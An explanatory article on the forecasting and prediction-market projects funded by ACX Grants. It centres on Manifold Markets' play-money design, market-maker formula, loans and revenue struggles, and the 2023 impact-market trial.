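# Forecasting and prediction market projects funded by ACX Grants, including Manifold Markets

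## What ACX Grants is and which forecasting projects it paid for

ACX Grants gives small grants to charitable and scientific projects. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, runs it through Astral Codex Ten (ACX), his blog on science, medicine, economics, politics and artificial intelligence. Many of its readers have ties to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out which uses of charitable money do the most good. Alexander has announced three general rounds of awards, in December 2021, early 2024 and autumn 2025. Most of the money has gone to medicine, biology, animal welfare and economic development, and a small part has gone to forecasting, meaning websites, tools and teaching that help people estimate the probabilities of future events more accurately. Manifold Markets, a site where anyone can open a prediction market, is the best-known recipient and received $20,000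 in the first round.

### How the programme works

In the first Astral Codex Ten call for applications, in November 2021, Alexander cheerfully called the scheme plagiarism of earlier quick-grant programmes. He argued that governments and billionaires already fund the large and obvious opportunities, so a person with a moderate sum to give may do more good by taking chances on projects too small or odd for them to notice. Applicants filled in a form that took about fifteen minutes. Alexander put up $250,000 from blog subscriptions, gifts from rich readers and the sale of a blog post as an NFT (a digital certificate of ownership).

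Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, published on 28 December 2021, reports a bigger response than planned, with 656 applications and an additional $1.3 million from outside donors. Only two of those donors let Alexander name them. One of them was Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Volunteers read the proposals by subject, with a panel for biology, one reader each for animal welfare and global health, and Clay Graubard for forecasting. Alexander made all the final decisions.

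Scott Alexander needed help judging the biology proposals. *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, Astral Codex Ten's February 2022 account of the round, reports that his five biology evaluators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, while his own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. He gave no such figure for forecasting, where he trusted his own judgment more, though not consistently. In December 2021 he had called himself a poseur in the field, but by February he described himself as "plausibly an expert" on prediction markets, adding that most of the few people who knew more worked at Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation.

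The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism, offered to fund every good AI-related application that Alexander received, and he passed them all on without considering them further. He kept the forecasting applications, as part of a stated aim to improve "forecasting infrastructure". This split may be why none of the four forecasting grants in the first round was for work on AI.

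Later rounds kept the same design with firmer administration. The Centre for Effective Altruism made most of the payments in the first round. Manifund, a charity that grew out of Manifold, one of the programme's grantees, has handled the payments since 2024. For the second round, Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* promised $250,000 from Alexander and $70,000 in non-binding pledges from others; the published awards came to about $1.3 million. For the third, Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant 2025* (2025) set out $200,000 of his own money and an expected $800,000 from other donors, with most grants between $5,000 and $50,000. Alexander also planned to replace some grants with agreements that give the programme a claim on future equity, because a few earlier grantees had become valuable companies.

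### Prices, probabilities and scores

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens. For example, if the question is whether a bill will pass by June, a Yes share pays $1 if it does and a No share pays $1 if it doesn't. Holding one of each guarantees $1, so the two prices should add up to $1. If Yes costs 75 cents, No should cost 25. A trader who thinks the bill has a 90% chance of passing values a Yes share at 90 cents, so they expect to gain 15 cents by buying at 75, and their buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% sells Yes shares or buys No shares, which pushes the Yes price down. The price settles when nobody with money available to trade expects to profit by moving it, and observers can then read a price of 75 cents as a 75% chance.

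A market's price only approximates the probability of an event. A 2% fee adds 1.5 cents to the price of a 75-cent share, so a trader who puts the true chance at 76% would expect to lose money by buying and has no reason to correct the price. In a market with few participants, one rich or stubborn person can hold the price wherever they like. The price also depends on resolution, the ruling on how the question turned out, because traders are in effect betting on what the judge will decide.

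Other forecasting platforms don't use trading. On Metaculus, the best known of them, each forecaster enters a probability, and the site combines the entries into a single forecast. It awards points for accuracy once the outcome is known, and one forecaster can gain without another losing. In a market, traders can move the price further by staking more, whereas the site's formula determines how much each person's entry counts in a combined forecast.

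A prediction market can use real money or play money that users cannot cash out. Real money attracts professionals, and careless bettors lose it, but using it brings in financial regulators and pushes a site towards sport and cryptocurrency prices, which are what most bettors want to bet on. Bored users can waste play money without any financial loss, but a play-money site can accept everyone and host questions that interest only a few dozen people.

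Probabilities from any method need to be checked against events. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a person who answers 50% to every question passes it if half the events happen, even though those answers don't show which events are more likely. The Brier score is more demanding. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, while a forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on them.

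Squaring the gap also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. The score can't be used to compare people who answered different questions, because easy questions improve everyone's score.

### Forecasting platforms and US law in late 2021

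Several forecasting platforms and real-money prediction markets already existed when Alexander was reading applications. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collected probabilities from volunteers on geopolitics, technology and the pandemic. CSET-Foretell, which was then moving from Georgetown University to the University of Maryland, did the same for questions of interest to US policymakers. The real-money markets included PredictIt, which covered politics, and the newer companies Polymarket and Kalshi.

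Polymarket let traders bet large sums on current events such as Covid case counts. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), said in an order against the company, *In the Matter of Blockratize, Inc. d/b/a Polymarket.com*, that the site had offered more than 900 markets since June 2020 and handled over $130 million in trades, and that users needed only an email address and a username to open an account. An automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price, adjusted the odds after each trade. The company wrote every question, and a committee of its staff settled any dispute about the answer.

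The CFTC considered a yes-or-no contract on an event to be a swap, a type of derivative that a company may offer to the public only on a registered exchange. It had approved Kalshi as such an exchange, or "designated contract market", in November 2020 (CFTC, 2020), but Polymarket had never registered. On 3 January 2022, six days after Alexander published his first list of winners, the CFTC ordered Polymarket to pay $1.4 million and wind down every market that did not comply with the law (CFTC, 2022). The penalty, already reduced because Polymarket had cooperated, was nearly as large as the entire first round of ACX Grants.

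Running real-money markets in the United States was nearly impossible for a new site with $20,000, so play money was the practical way to start. The law has since changed. In 2024 a federal district court sided with Kalshi on whether a registered exchange could list contracts on political events (Dentons, *Kalshi v. CFTC*, 2024).

### The forecasting grants

The four 2021 awards covered different parts of the field. Nuño Sempere, a researcher and newsletter writer, received money for Metaforecast, a search engine for predictions across many platforms, and for a Twitter bot to track people's public predictions and bets. Nikos Bosse, a doctoral student working on infectious-disease forecasting, proposed a wiki on subjects such as scoring rules. Nathan Young was already writing questions for Metaculus, and Alexander described his grant as a vote of confidence.

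The largest award went to James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen for Mantic Markets, soon renamed Manifold. Unlike Polymarket, it would let any user pose a question, however subjective, and decide the answer with no appeal. That user might also receive 1% of the money traded. Alexander wrote that he had no idea how this would work out. He could see it rewarding people who built a reputation for fair rulings, and also people who built one in order to betray it later.

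| Round | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen | Manifold Markets | $20,000 |
| 2021 | Nuño Sempere | Metaforecast and its Twitter bot | $10,000 |
| 2021 | Nikos Bosse | A wiki about forecasting | $5,000 |
| 2021 | Nathan Young | Metaculus questions and outreach | $5,000 |
| 2023 | 18 small projects | Trial impact market | about $31,000 |
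| 2024 | "S", an adviser to a European government | Manuals and workshops for EU policy-makers | $7,000 |
| 2025 | Nuño Sempere | Sentinel, a team that watches for disasters | $50,000 |
| 2025 | Simon Chen | Automated forecasting with language models | $25,000 |
| 2025 | Charlie Molthrop | Simpler displays of prediction-market results | $5,000 |
| **Total** | | | **about $158,000** |

The total combines different kinds of funding. The 2023 sum comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*. Private investors funded those projects first, and Alexander then bought the credit from whoever held it, at prices that judges had set after seeing the work. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* also defined the subject broadly, inviting anything that tried to improve knowledge of the future. The Sentinel grant includes money from an outside funder, whom Alexander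 brought in because Sempere also evaluates applications for the programme. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) does not give each funder's share of the $50,000.

Forecasting has never been a large part of ACX Grants. The $40,000 it received in 2021 was about 2.6% of the $1.55 million that Alexander said he had raised, or 2.4% of the roughly $1.65 million total of the 38 published awards; some donors had increased their contributions at the last minute. The only forecasting award that Astral Codex Ten listed in 2024 was about 0.5% of that round. In 2025 the share rose to nearly 5%, and that round accounts for half of the total in the table.

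GiveWell, which rates charities by their cost-effectiveness, estimates that about $5,000 given to a malaria charity saves a life. Alexander used this estimate to judge such sums. By that measure, the four 2021 grants had to do as much good as saving eight people to match the same donation to a malaria charity.

Soon after the awards, Sempere remarked that the $40,000 felt like a significant part of all the money available for small forecasting experiments, and that this was probably not how things should be. He had an interest in the matter, as a recipient who hoped to apply for more. Investors had put $30 million into Kalshi and an initial $4 million into Polymarket, and Open Philanthropy made grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars to established researchers, but people with small projects had few sources of funding. Sempere also thought, with hindsight, that he should have asked Alexander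 for more money and proposed something more ambitious.

In February 2022 an anonymous donor gave Sempere $10,000 to hand out through his newsletter. The gift followed what *We are giving $10k as forecasting micro-grants* (Sempere, 2022) called the "apparent success" of ACX Grants. Hardly any of the projects could have had results six weeks after the awards, so the success must have been in the number of applicants and donors that the programme had attracted.

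Manifold's rise affected Alexander's later grants. In 2024 he funded a platform for assurance contracts (agreements that bind people only if enough others sign up), even though a similar site already existed. He explained in a footnote that Manifold had taught him to see rival platforms as extra lottery tickets, but he worried that he was reading too much into one dramatic case.

The group of people involved has stayed small. James Grugett was among the donors to the 2024 round, and the two forecasting evaluators in 2025, Austin Chen and Sempere, were both grantees from 2021. They know the field well, and Alexander brought in outside money for the award to Sempere, but a newcomer with a forecasting proposal in 2025 still faced a panel of past grantees.

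That round drew 654 applications, almost exactly as many as the first, and Alexander funded 42 of them. He expected the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027, but does not appear to have opened it as of early December 2026.

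## Manifold Markets: how it works and what became of it

The largest of the 2021 forecasting grants went to Austin Chen, James Grugett and Stephen Grugett, who already had a play-money test version of their site online when Alexander published his list of winners. They proposed a riskier version in which people would bet cryptocurrency and whoever wrote a question would have the final say on its answer. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander nicknamed this the "Chaotic Evil" version of a prediction market. He worried that a trusted question writer could make a false ruling and take the traders' crypto. The founders expected many of the questions to come from minor internet celebrities, who would at least have a reputation to lose.

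### From cryptocurrency to play money

The founders soon dropped cryptocurrency, and Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022) gives gambling law as the reason. Each new user received 1,000 mana, the site's play money, and could buy more at 100 mana to the dollar. Users could not turn mana back into cash, but they could have Manifold donate its value to charity at the same rate.

This removed most of the profit from cheating, because a dishonest author could now steal only mana. Manifold also dropped its rule against appeals. Authors still judge their own questions, but moderators can overturn their rulings in exceptional cases. Only moderators and staff can now cancel a market and return everyone's stake, which any author could do in 2022.

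Manifold's currency, mana, is play money, which raises the question of why anyone would try hard to win it. Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* that a pile of mana works as a reputation score. People can buy mana, which would spoil the score, so Manifold bases reputation on trading profits. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, argues in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026) that such markets don't need real money, and cites an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago. He has a stake in the answer because he has made his living from prediction markets as an entrepreneur.

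Low stakes also allowed questions that no commercial exchange would list. Alexander announced the site's opening in early 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 211*. By then, members of a writing circle he knew were already betting on when they would finish their stories. One of his housemates had opened a market on whether she would get pregnant, and another, who helped with childcare, was buying shares "as a hedge".

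### How the market maker sets a price

Manifold uses an automated market maker so that people can bet without waiting for someone to take the other side. On a question that attracts few traders, such as one about a housemate's pregnancy, that wait might last days. Each market has a pool of Yes and No shares, and software trades from the pool at a price set by a formula.

The formula for yes-or-no questions dates from 15 March 2022, according to Manifold's *Guide to YES/NO markets* (2022). The founders adapted it from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, with a suggestion from a user called Pepe. Bettors now know what a winning bet will pay out when they place it, whereas later bets could shrink that payout under the older system. A user's post, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), describes the 2022 system as still in use for these questions.

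If the pool holds Y Yes shares and N No shares, each trade must leave this quantity unchanged:

Yᵖ × N¹⁻ᵖ

Here p is the probability the author chose when opening the market. If p is 50%, the two exponents are equal, so the rule keeps Y × N constant. The price of a Yes share is then N / (Y + N), so Yes shares become more expensive as the pool runs short of them.

Suppose the pool holds 100 shares of each kind, which puts the price at 50%, and a trader bets 10 mana on Yes. Leaving out fees, the market maker does the following:

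1. It turns the 10 mana into 10 Yes shares and 10 No shares. One of each always pays exactly 1 mana in total, so it can create pairs without risk. The pool now holds 110 of each.
2. It gives the trader enough Yes shares to bring Y × N back to 10,000. With 110 No shares in the pool, it must keep 10,000 / 110 = 90.9 Yes shares, so the trader gets 19.1.
3. The new price is 110 / (90.9 + 110), or about 54.8%.

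Manifold (2022) wrote the same calculation as one equation in a draft for a later version: (b − y + L)ᵖ (b + L)¹⁻ᵖ = L, where L is the number of shares of each kind in the pool, b is the bet and y is the number of shares bought. If L = 100, b = 10 and p = ½, then y = 19.1. The library *prediction_market*, written by outside programmers, also starts by turning a $10 bet into ten shares of each kind.

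The trader has paid an average of 52.4% for shares that started at 50%, because the price rose during the purchase. A second bet of 10 mana would buy only 17.6 shares and push the price to 59.0%. If the event happens, the first trader makes a profit of 9.1 mana, and the pool, left with 90.9 winning shares, loses the same amount. That loss falls on whoever funded the pool. In late 2022 this was usually the market's author, who paid 100 mana to open a market, enough to fund a pool the size of the one in this example. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes extra contributions to the pool as a subsidy for getting a question answered, and warns that they are very unlikely to make money. Authors earned something back through a fee on each purchase, which would have been about 0.45 mana on the 10-mana bet.

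A price means more in a larger pool, because each bet moves it less. With 1,000 shares of each kind, the same 10-mana bet would move the price only to 50.5%. In the 100-share pool, 200 mana is enough to move the price from 50% to 90%, and in 2022 every new user received 1,000 mana for free. Other traders can profit by correcting a mistaken price, but only if they notice it. Manifold now fills trades from limit orders, which are users' standing offers to bet at a price they name, before it uses the pool.

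### The search for revenue

Astral Codex Ten reported that by late 2022 Manifold had raised $2.4 million in grants and seed money, and had about 10,000 markets and 300 users on an average day. The EA Forum's *Manifold Markets* page attributes $1.5 million to the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and over $340,000 to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder close to effective altruism. Together, they provided about three quarters of the total.

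Chen left on 2 April 2024 and gave back the shares he had not yet earned. In *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, posted under the name akrolsmir, he said that the site had achieved its original aim and called the next goals, more daily users and another round of investment, "deeply uninspiring". It bothered him when the team's work got people addicted. He had also lost some faith in prediction markets. He argued that a yes-or-no market conveys too little information to guide decisions, and that Manifold had failed to use its own markets for this purpose. He expected AI systems to do most of the betting and forecasting soon. Chen went on to work on Manifund, Manifold's charitable offshoot.

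Later that month Manifold announced that from 1 May it would cut the value of mana tenfold, to 1,000 to the dollar. In an explanation signed with Stephen Grugett's initials, the company wrote that "Manifold isn't working as a business." Grugett thought cash prizes could save it, but they would turn the mana in circulation into a debt that the company had to be able to pay. Users had bought about $130,000 of mana in the site's whole history, while Manifold was on course to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, most of it funded by a grant. Grugett denied that the change was a devaluation, since anyone could donate their whole balance at the old rate first. That defence works only for people who heard in time, because 1,000 mana that could send $10 to charity in April could send only $1 in May.

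Manifold introduced the cash prizes in September 2024 through a separate currency, sweepcash. Its *Sweepstakes FAQ* says that selected questions had a sweepcash market on the same page as the mana market. The company used the sweepstake as its legal model, which it saw as a tested way around the federal limits on election and sports markets. Under this model, traders had to prove their identity, and nobody in Washington, D.C. or outside the United States could take part.

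The presidential election that autumn brought 4 million page views. In January 2025 Manifold told investors that monthly mana sales had risen from $10,000 to $150,000. It sought $4 million to $6 million to build a "sportsbook for everything", an app for cash-prize markets on sport, entertainment and news. Grugett, by then chief executive, expected the Trump administration to deregulate prediction markets but thought sweepstakes would still be worth pursuing.

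Two months later the company shut sweepcash down. Manifold gave investors two main reasons. Federal limits on election and sports markets had ended, which favoured established exchanges such as Kalshi, and "more importantly", too few people had used sweepcash. Users found the two currencies confusing and associated the site with play money. The second reason is more convincing, because Grugett had predicted the deregulation in January and backed sweepstakes anyway. The company, now a team of three, planned to earn money from businesses, through a job board and sponsored forecasting tournaments, and to make AI its main subject.

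Manifold does not appear to have published figures for its users, staff or finances in late 2026. In mid-2025 it counted more than 150,000 markets and 30 million trades. Its most recent substantial announcement, *New financial system* (2026), is about mana loans. One user complained in the comments that the company had never broken even. Another exchange, MNX, launched in February 2026 for AI questions, as a user noted on Manifold.

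Grugett was right that the money would be in sport, but it went to Kalshi. Kalshi's customers had traded $24.2 billion on the football World Cup by 14 July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, and its valuation had risen from $11 billion in December 2025 to $40 billion in late June. The last valuation Alexander reported for Manifold was $22 million, about 1,800 times smaller. Fortune put Kalshi's revenue above $2 billion a year in the summer, while the research firm Sacra estimated an annual rate of $4 billion in July and $5 billion by the end of October. Polymarket is smaller than Kalshi but still much larger than Manifold. It bought a licensed exchange and opened in the United States in May 2026, when Asplund, in *Polymarket at $375M/year*, reported talks about raising money at a $15 billion valuation.

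### Accuracy and incentives

Manifold tends to do worse than its rivals on questions that several platforms share. Brier.fyi, a website that compares platforms, gave it a D, which Sempere thought unfair. His *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) notes that Manifold's probabilities are still well calibrated and that it has far more markets than the others. When a question also appears on Polymarket, readers can find a better price there. Manifold is most useful for questions on which no rival has a market, and a head-to-head comparison can't measure its accuracy on those.

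In 2024, a regular user of both Manifold and Metaculus criticized Manifold more sharply. The critic cited average Brier scores of 0.168 for Manifold and 0.111 for Metaculus, where lower is better. Those figures come from the platforms and cover different questions, so they are weak evidence of which site forecasts better. In one of Alexander's forecasting contests, however, Manifold did worse than a simple average of predictions from the same number of people. The critic also found that Manifold's markets had overestimated how often events would happen.

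Another frequent user replied that the contest took place early in the site's life, before good traders had enough mana to correct prices, and that the bias had disappeared from markets since July 2023. This user thought an early comparison with Metaculus on shared questions had the same weakness. Metaculus had many more forecasters on those questions, and some of the Manifold markets had probably seen fewer than ten trades.

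The critic's deeper objection was about who ends up with mana. In theory, good forecasters get richer and so gain more influence over prices. On Manifold, people could also get rich in ways that had little to do with forecasting:

- The site rewarded authors for engaging questions, which need not be useful ones.
- Some markets turned on how much the richest traders would spend. One of them, Whales vs Minnows, accounted for half the profits of the top trader at the time.
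- Biased traders could simply buy more mana, and the company needed them to.

The defender answered that the 2024 changes had dealt with most of this. Authors now had to fund their own pools, and Manifold had started hiding the markets about rich traders' spending and stopped lending mana, which had left people with negative balances. The critic pointed out that people who had grown rich under the old rules still had their mana, though the biggest winner of Whales vs Minnows had since lost it all on bad predictions, as is meant to happen in a prediction market.

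Parts of the defence look weaker in hindsight. By spring 2026 Manifold was again giving 100 mana a week to users who created a market, and it had brought back the loans.

### Loans and a debt of 5 million mana

Manifold offers loans because prices in long-term markets understate probabilities. A share that will pay 1 mana in five years ties up its owner's mana until then, so even someone certain of the outcome will pay less than 1 mana for it. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes the original loan system. Each day Manifold lent the trader 1% of the stake still tied up, and the trader repaid the loans when the market resolved. After 69 days the trader had half the stake back to bet with, and after a year about 97%.

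But traders can lose what they borrow. The newsletter describes a user who noticed that markets rarely get close to 100% even when the outcome is certain. He borrowed heavily from Manifold and other users, then lost the mana betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and finally the Canadian Conservatives. He tried to escape by getting the market on the Canadian election resolved incorrectly and quickly repaying his debts, but the transfers were reversed, and he ended up about 5 million mana in debt. This was close to the fraud that Alexander had imagined in 2021, except that the culprit was a desperate trader and other people could reverse the damage.

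The rules of January 2026 limit borrowing to 10% of a user's net worth per day and 5% per market, which makes it harder to stake everything on one election. But they also raised the overall limit from 50% of net worth to 100%, and by the spring the most expensive subscription allowed loans of three times a user's equity (the value of their positions minus their debts). Someone who borrows that much and puts it all into new positions loses all their equity if those positions fall by a third. Manifold warns users that their balances can still go negative.

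The company also tried paying 5% annual interest on open positions, which would have addressed the pricing problem without debt. It withdrew the offer after users created fake markets to collect the interest.

### How much credit the $20,000 can take

The grant was less than 1% of what Manifold had raised by late 2022, and it went to people who had already built a working test version. Alexander's publicity may have helped more than the money. He announced the site's opening to his readers and often linked to its markets, and several grantees told him that exposure on his blog had been as important as the cash. He also hoped his endorsement had helped some grantees win larger FTX grants later, but he gave no evidence for any particular case.

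In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, published in 2025, he called Manifold "one of our biggest success stories" and credited its founders with several further projects, among them Manifund and these four:

- Manifest is a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on prediction markets and much else.
- Manifold.Love began as a dating site where people bet on who would get on, and is now a separate business in which Manifold took a 10% stake.
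- Mox is a shared workspace in San Francisco for start-ups, charities and artists.
- Codebuff is a start-up that makes an AI coding tool.

Alexander added that he "probably can't take full credit for all of this", which is an understatement. Chen and the Grugetts worked fast. Alexander recalled asking two or three teams to discuss something he needed, and the Manifold team had built it before some of the others replied. A team that fast might well have found $20,000 elsewhere.

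Alexander also used Manifold's value in a rough estimate of what the whole programme had achieved. He put the combined value of start-ups from the first two rounds at about $50 million. An investor who backs companies at the earliest stage typically gets about 5%, which would be worth $2.5 million. Only about a fifth of the grants went to would-be start-ups, so if the rest did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. That makes a total of $12.5 million, compared with the programme's cost of about $3 million. Alexander offered the result as a sanity check, and it isn't reliable enough to be more than that, because ACX Grants owned no such stake and the $10 million figure assumes that the charitable projects did as well as the companies.

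The $50 million figure is also doubtful. Manifold's $22 million is the largest clear figure in it, and Alexander acknowledged that this valuation was old and that the company had struggled to find revenue. His figures for Valuebase, a land-valuation company that grew out of another 2021 grant, contradict one another. In the main text he values it at $14 million, but in a footnote he writes that it has raised $14 million, "suggesting a valuation in the mid 9 digits", or hundreds of millions of dollars. In the same footnote he puts the total for Valuebase, Manifold and a $5 million drug company at $50 million to $100 million, and describes Manifold's valuation as the highest of the three. If so, the total cannot exceed $49 million, and with Valuebase at $14 million it is $41 million.

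## The smaller forecasting grants and the 2023 trial of an impact market

None of the other forecasting projects funded in 2021 grew the way Manifold did. Nuño Sempere kept Metaforecast running, while Nikos Bosse and Nathan Young soon set their projects aside for other work. In late 2022 Alexander asked his grantees to rate their progress out of 10, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected". Sempere gave himself 8, Young 6 and Bosse 4. The programme average was 6.5, and Alexander suggested that grantees might be inflating their scores to look good.

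### What became of the direct grants

Sempere hired a developer, who improved the software behind Metaforecast and added features before leaving for other forecasting work. In 2025 the site was still online, but Sempere told Astral Codex Ten that the upkeep had been costly and that he maintained it only occasionally. A search engine that covers many platforms needs repairs whenever one of them changes its site, and a single payment of $10,000 can't fund those repairs for many years. He said the dashboards he had added "didn't take off". He suggested that programmers who want forecasting data might now prefer Adjacent News because its maintainer has more energy, though he warned that this could change.

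Bosse's wiki had an active community in its first year, although Bosse himself had already stopped making progress on it. By 2025 it still existed but had gone quiet. Young won much larger grants, including money for a platform that generates forecasting questions, and put Alexander's grant on hold with Alexander's approval. He still hoped to post some questions on Manifold or Metaculus. Young's later success suggests Alexander's confidence in him was justified, but there is no evidence that the $5,000 helped him get the larger grants.

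The 2024 grant to teach forecasting to EU policy-makers failed in its original form. A year later, the anonymous grantee was working on the same agenda with a think tank and had been running workshops for policy-makers for two months.

Charlie Molthrop, who received $5,000 in 2025, wants to present market odds to people who have no interest in trading. *Charlie's Forecasting Tools*, an earlier proposal, offered to build a list of 15 tools at $50 an hour, about $17,000 of work, but raised nothing. The newer proposal, Manifund's *Normie-friendly interfaces for prediction markets and their probabilities*, has three levels of ambition, and Alexander funded the lowest. Its main feature is a timeline that places future events on the dates Manifold's traders expect.

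The timeline was broken when Molthrop applied. In the summer of 2026 he reported that he had fixed it and that the novelist Robin Sloan had featured it in a newsletter. He had also built a connector that lets AI assistants use Manifold, but had not tested or released it. His Twitter bot for sudden price moves was not running. Austin Chen, who evaluated the application, liked Molthrop's product sense but doubted that better dashboards were the best use of it. Molthrop agreed that he didn't want to leave another dashboard "collecting dust". He proposed to judge himself by how many people he reached and what they responded to, but he gave no such figures in his update.

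### How the impact market worked

According to Chen in Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?*, Alexander never much liked choosing winners. After the first round of ACX Grants, he and Chen became interested in an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and from Vitalik Buterin. A charitable funder could wait until a project had finished and then pay for what it had achieved, which is easier to judge than a plan. Founders need money before they start, so an impact market raises it from investors, who buy impact certificates, or shares in the credit for the project, and hope to sell them to the funder later at a profit.

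Chen and Rachel Weinberg built a site for this in less than two weeks. It became Manifund, whose legal entity Manifold had originally set up so that its users could donate their winnings to charity. The trial began in March 2023 and was open only to forecasting projects. It had four steps:

1. A founder described a project, offered some or all of its certificates for sale, and set the lowest valuation they would accept.
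2. Investors bid for the certificates in an auction, and the founder spent the money on the work.
3. After six months, five judges, among them Alexander and Chen, each put a dollar value on the project.
4. Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median of the five values.

Astral Codex Ten originally announced a different last step, in which Alexander would divide a fixed pot among the projects in proportion to their value. An investor could then have lost money on a good project just because another did very well. Alexander committed $20,000, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Update*, an anonymous donor offered to double it if enough projects deserved the money.

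Only accredited investors could take part, which in the United States means people with more than $1 million or an income above $200,000 a year. The FTX Future Fund had obtained legal opinions that impact markets were legal with this restriction. Alexander did not fully trust these opinions because he thought the lawyers worked for FTX. He promised to refund investors up to $20,000 if the government stopped the trial.

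OPTIC is a forecasting tournament for university students. Its co-founder Saul Munn kept 22% of the project's certificates, and three investors bought the rest. One of them, Domenic Denicola, paid $3,306 for 66%, which valued the project at about $5,000. The pilot drew 31 competitors, and the organisers were soon planning three more events. The project's final value was $9,200, so Denicola received $6,072 for his stake, a profit of $2,766, and Munn received $2,024 for his.

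### What the investors got for their money

Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. The judges' median valuations totaled $21,125, and Astral Codex Ten reported in October 2023 that only one project made its investors a profit at those prices. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. OPTIC must have been one of the two that received higher offers, so Denicola would have lost money at the judges' price. Even the higher total was less than investors had paid, and part of it went to founders who had kept certificates.

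| Project | Investors' valuation | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality classes at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC | about $5,000 | $9,200 |
| Manifolio, a betting calculator | about $5,300 | $7,000 or $9,200 |
| David Rhys Bernard's study of long-run forecasts | about $3,000 | $2,000 |
| The Base Rate Times | no investor at $20,000 | $6,000 |

The only project that was profitable from the start had little to do with forecasting. Max Morawski planned to teach about ten students the basics of rationality and effective altruism, and 60 turned up. His project accounted for more than a third of the judges' original total. Investors spent $32,920 on the other projects, which the judges valued at $13,625.

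Its valuation was also the easiest to dispute. Alexander roughly estimated its value at $100,000, based on how many students might become lifelong donors or charity workers, but most judges settled on $5,000 to $10,000. One reader found it close to parody for a panel of rationalists to value teaching rationality so highly without waiting to see what the students did. Alexander replied that a class of 60 was far more than he would have expected.

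Manifolio, by Will Howard, tells Manifold users how much to bet. It applies the Kelly rule, which finds the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. Someone who thinks an event has probability p, and can buy Yes shares at price c, should stake this fraction of their money:

(p − c) / (1 − c)

A trader who believes in a 90% chance and sees a price of 75 cents should therefore bet 0.15 / 0.25, or 60% of their balance. This assumes that the bet doesn't change the price, but on Manifold a large bet does. When Alexander tried Manifolio with a balance of 44,000 mana, it recommended a bet of 207, probably because a larger one would have moved the price. The judges thought the tool was well made but marked it down because few people used it. Alexander's payout figures imply a final value of $9,200, while Manifund lists $7,000. The investors made a profit at either value.

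Rhys Bernard, a doctoral student and researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, wanted to pay 30 superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) to predict the long-run results of randomised experiments. The resulting paper analyses 25,000 forecasts about seven experiments from 1,400 respondents. By some measures the expert forecasters beat academics, mainly because they were better calibrated. Respondents greatly overestimated how closely long-run outcomes follow short-run ones. This is a problem for the impact market, whose judges had to infer a project's lasting value from its first six months. The study was the most substantial research that Alexander described from the trial, but the project's investors lost a third of their money.

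The best-funded project spent $8,000 subsidising markets on Polymarket. It worked as planned, but the judges could not see what it added to the many real-money markets already there. Alexander took it as evidence that the investors had chosen badly. Chen pointed out in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that a member of the founder's family had supplied 93% of the money, so it was closer to a founder paying for his own project. The investors' results look much better without this project, since they spent about $26,000 on the other work, which was worth $21,000 to $31,000.

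Other projects produced little or nothing. One founder had raised $540 and promised code, models, data and a paper, but had published none of them. He blamed his perfectionism and said he had overestimated how much working time $540 could buy.

### Prices, judges and conflicts of interest

The market failed to fund the Base Rate Times, a news site built around prediction-market odds, though it should have been easy to fund. Its founder, Marcel van Diemen, would not sell at a valuation below $20,000, nobody bought, and he built it with his own money. The judges valued the site at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project in the trial. Investors were right to refuse, since they would have lost 70% of their money at his price. In an ordinary grant round, van Diemen could have asked for what the site cost to build, and Alexander thought he would have got it.

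Morawski made the opposite mistake. He sold all his certificates for $300, so the entire $7,500 went to his investor, and Alexander offered to cover some of his other expenses. Founders were pricing something nobody had sold before, with few bidders to correct them. One reader proposed having every founder sell a 75% share and using the auction only to set the price. Manifund's team liked the idea, though it wouldn't have helped van Diemen unless he had also lowered his minimum.

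Devansh Mehta's project, his own blockchain-based impact market for investigative journalism in India, exposed a problem with the judging. Marcus Abramovitch, who became a judge by topping Manifold's rankings, valued it at $50,000. The other four judges valued it much lower, and the median was $1,000. Abramovitch explained that he saw a 5% to 10% chance of the project becoming worth more than $1 million, and 5% of $1 million is $50,000. Chen had called the valuation crazy for some design mock-ups and a little code, but found it "kinda reasonable" when explained this way.

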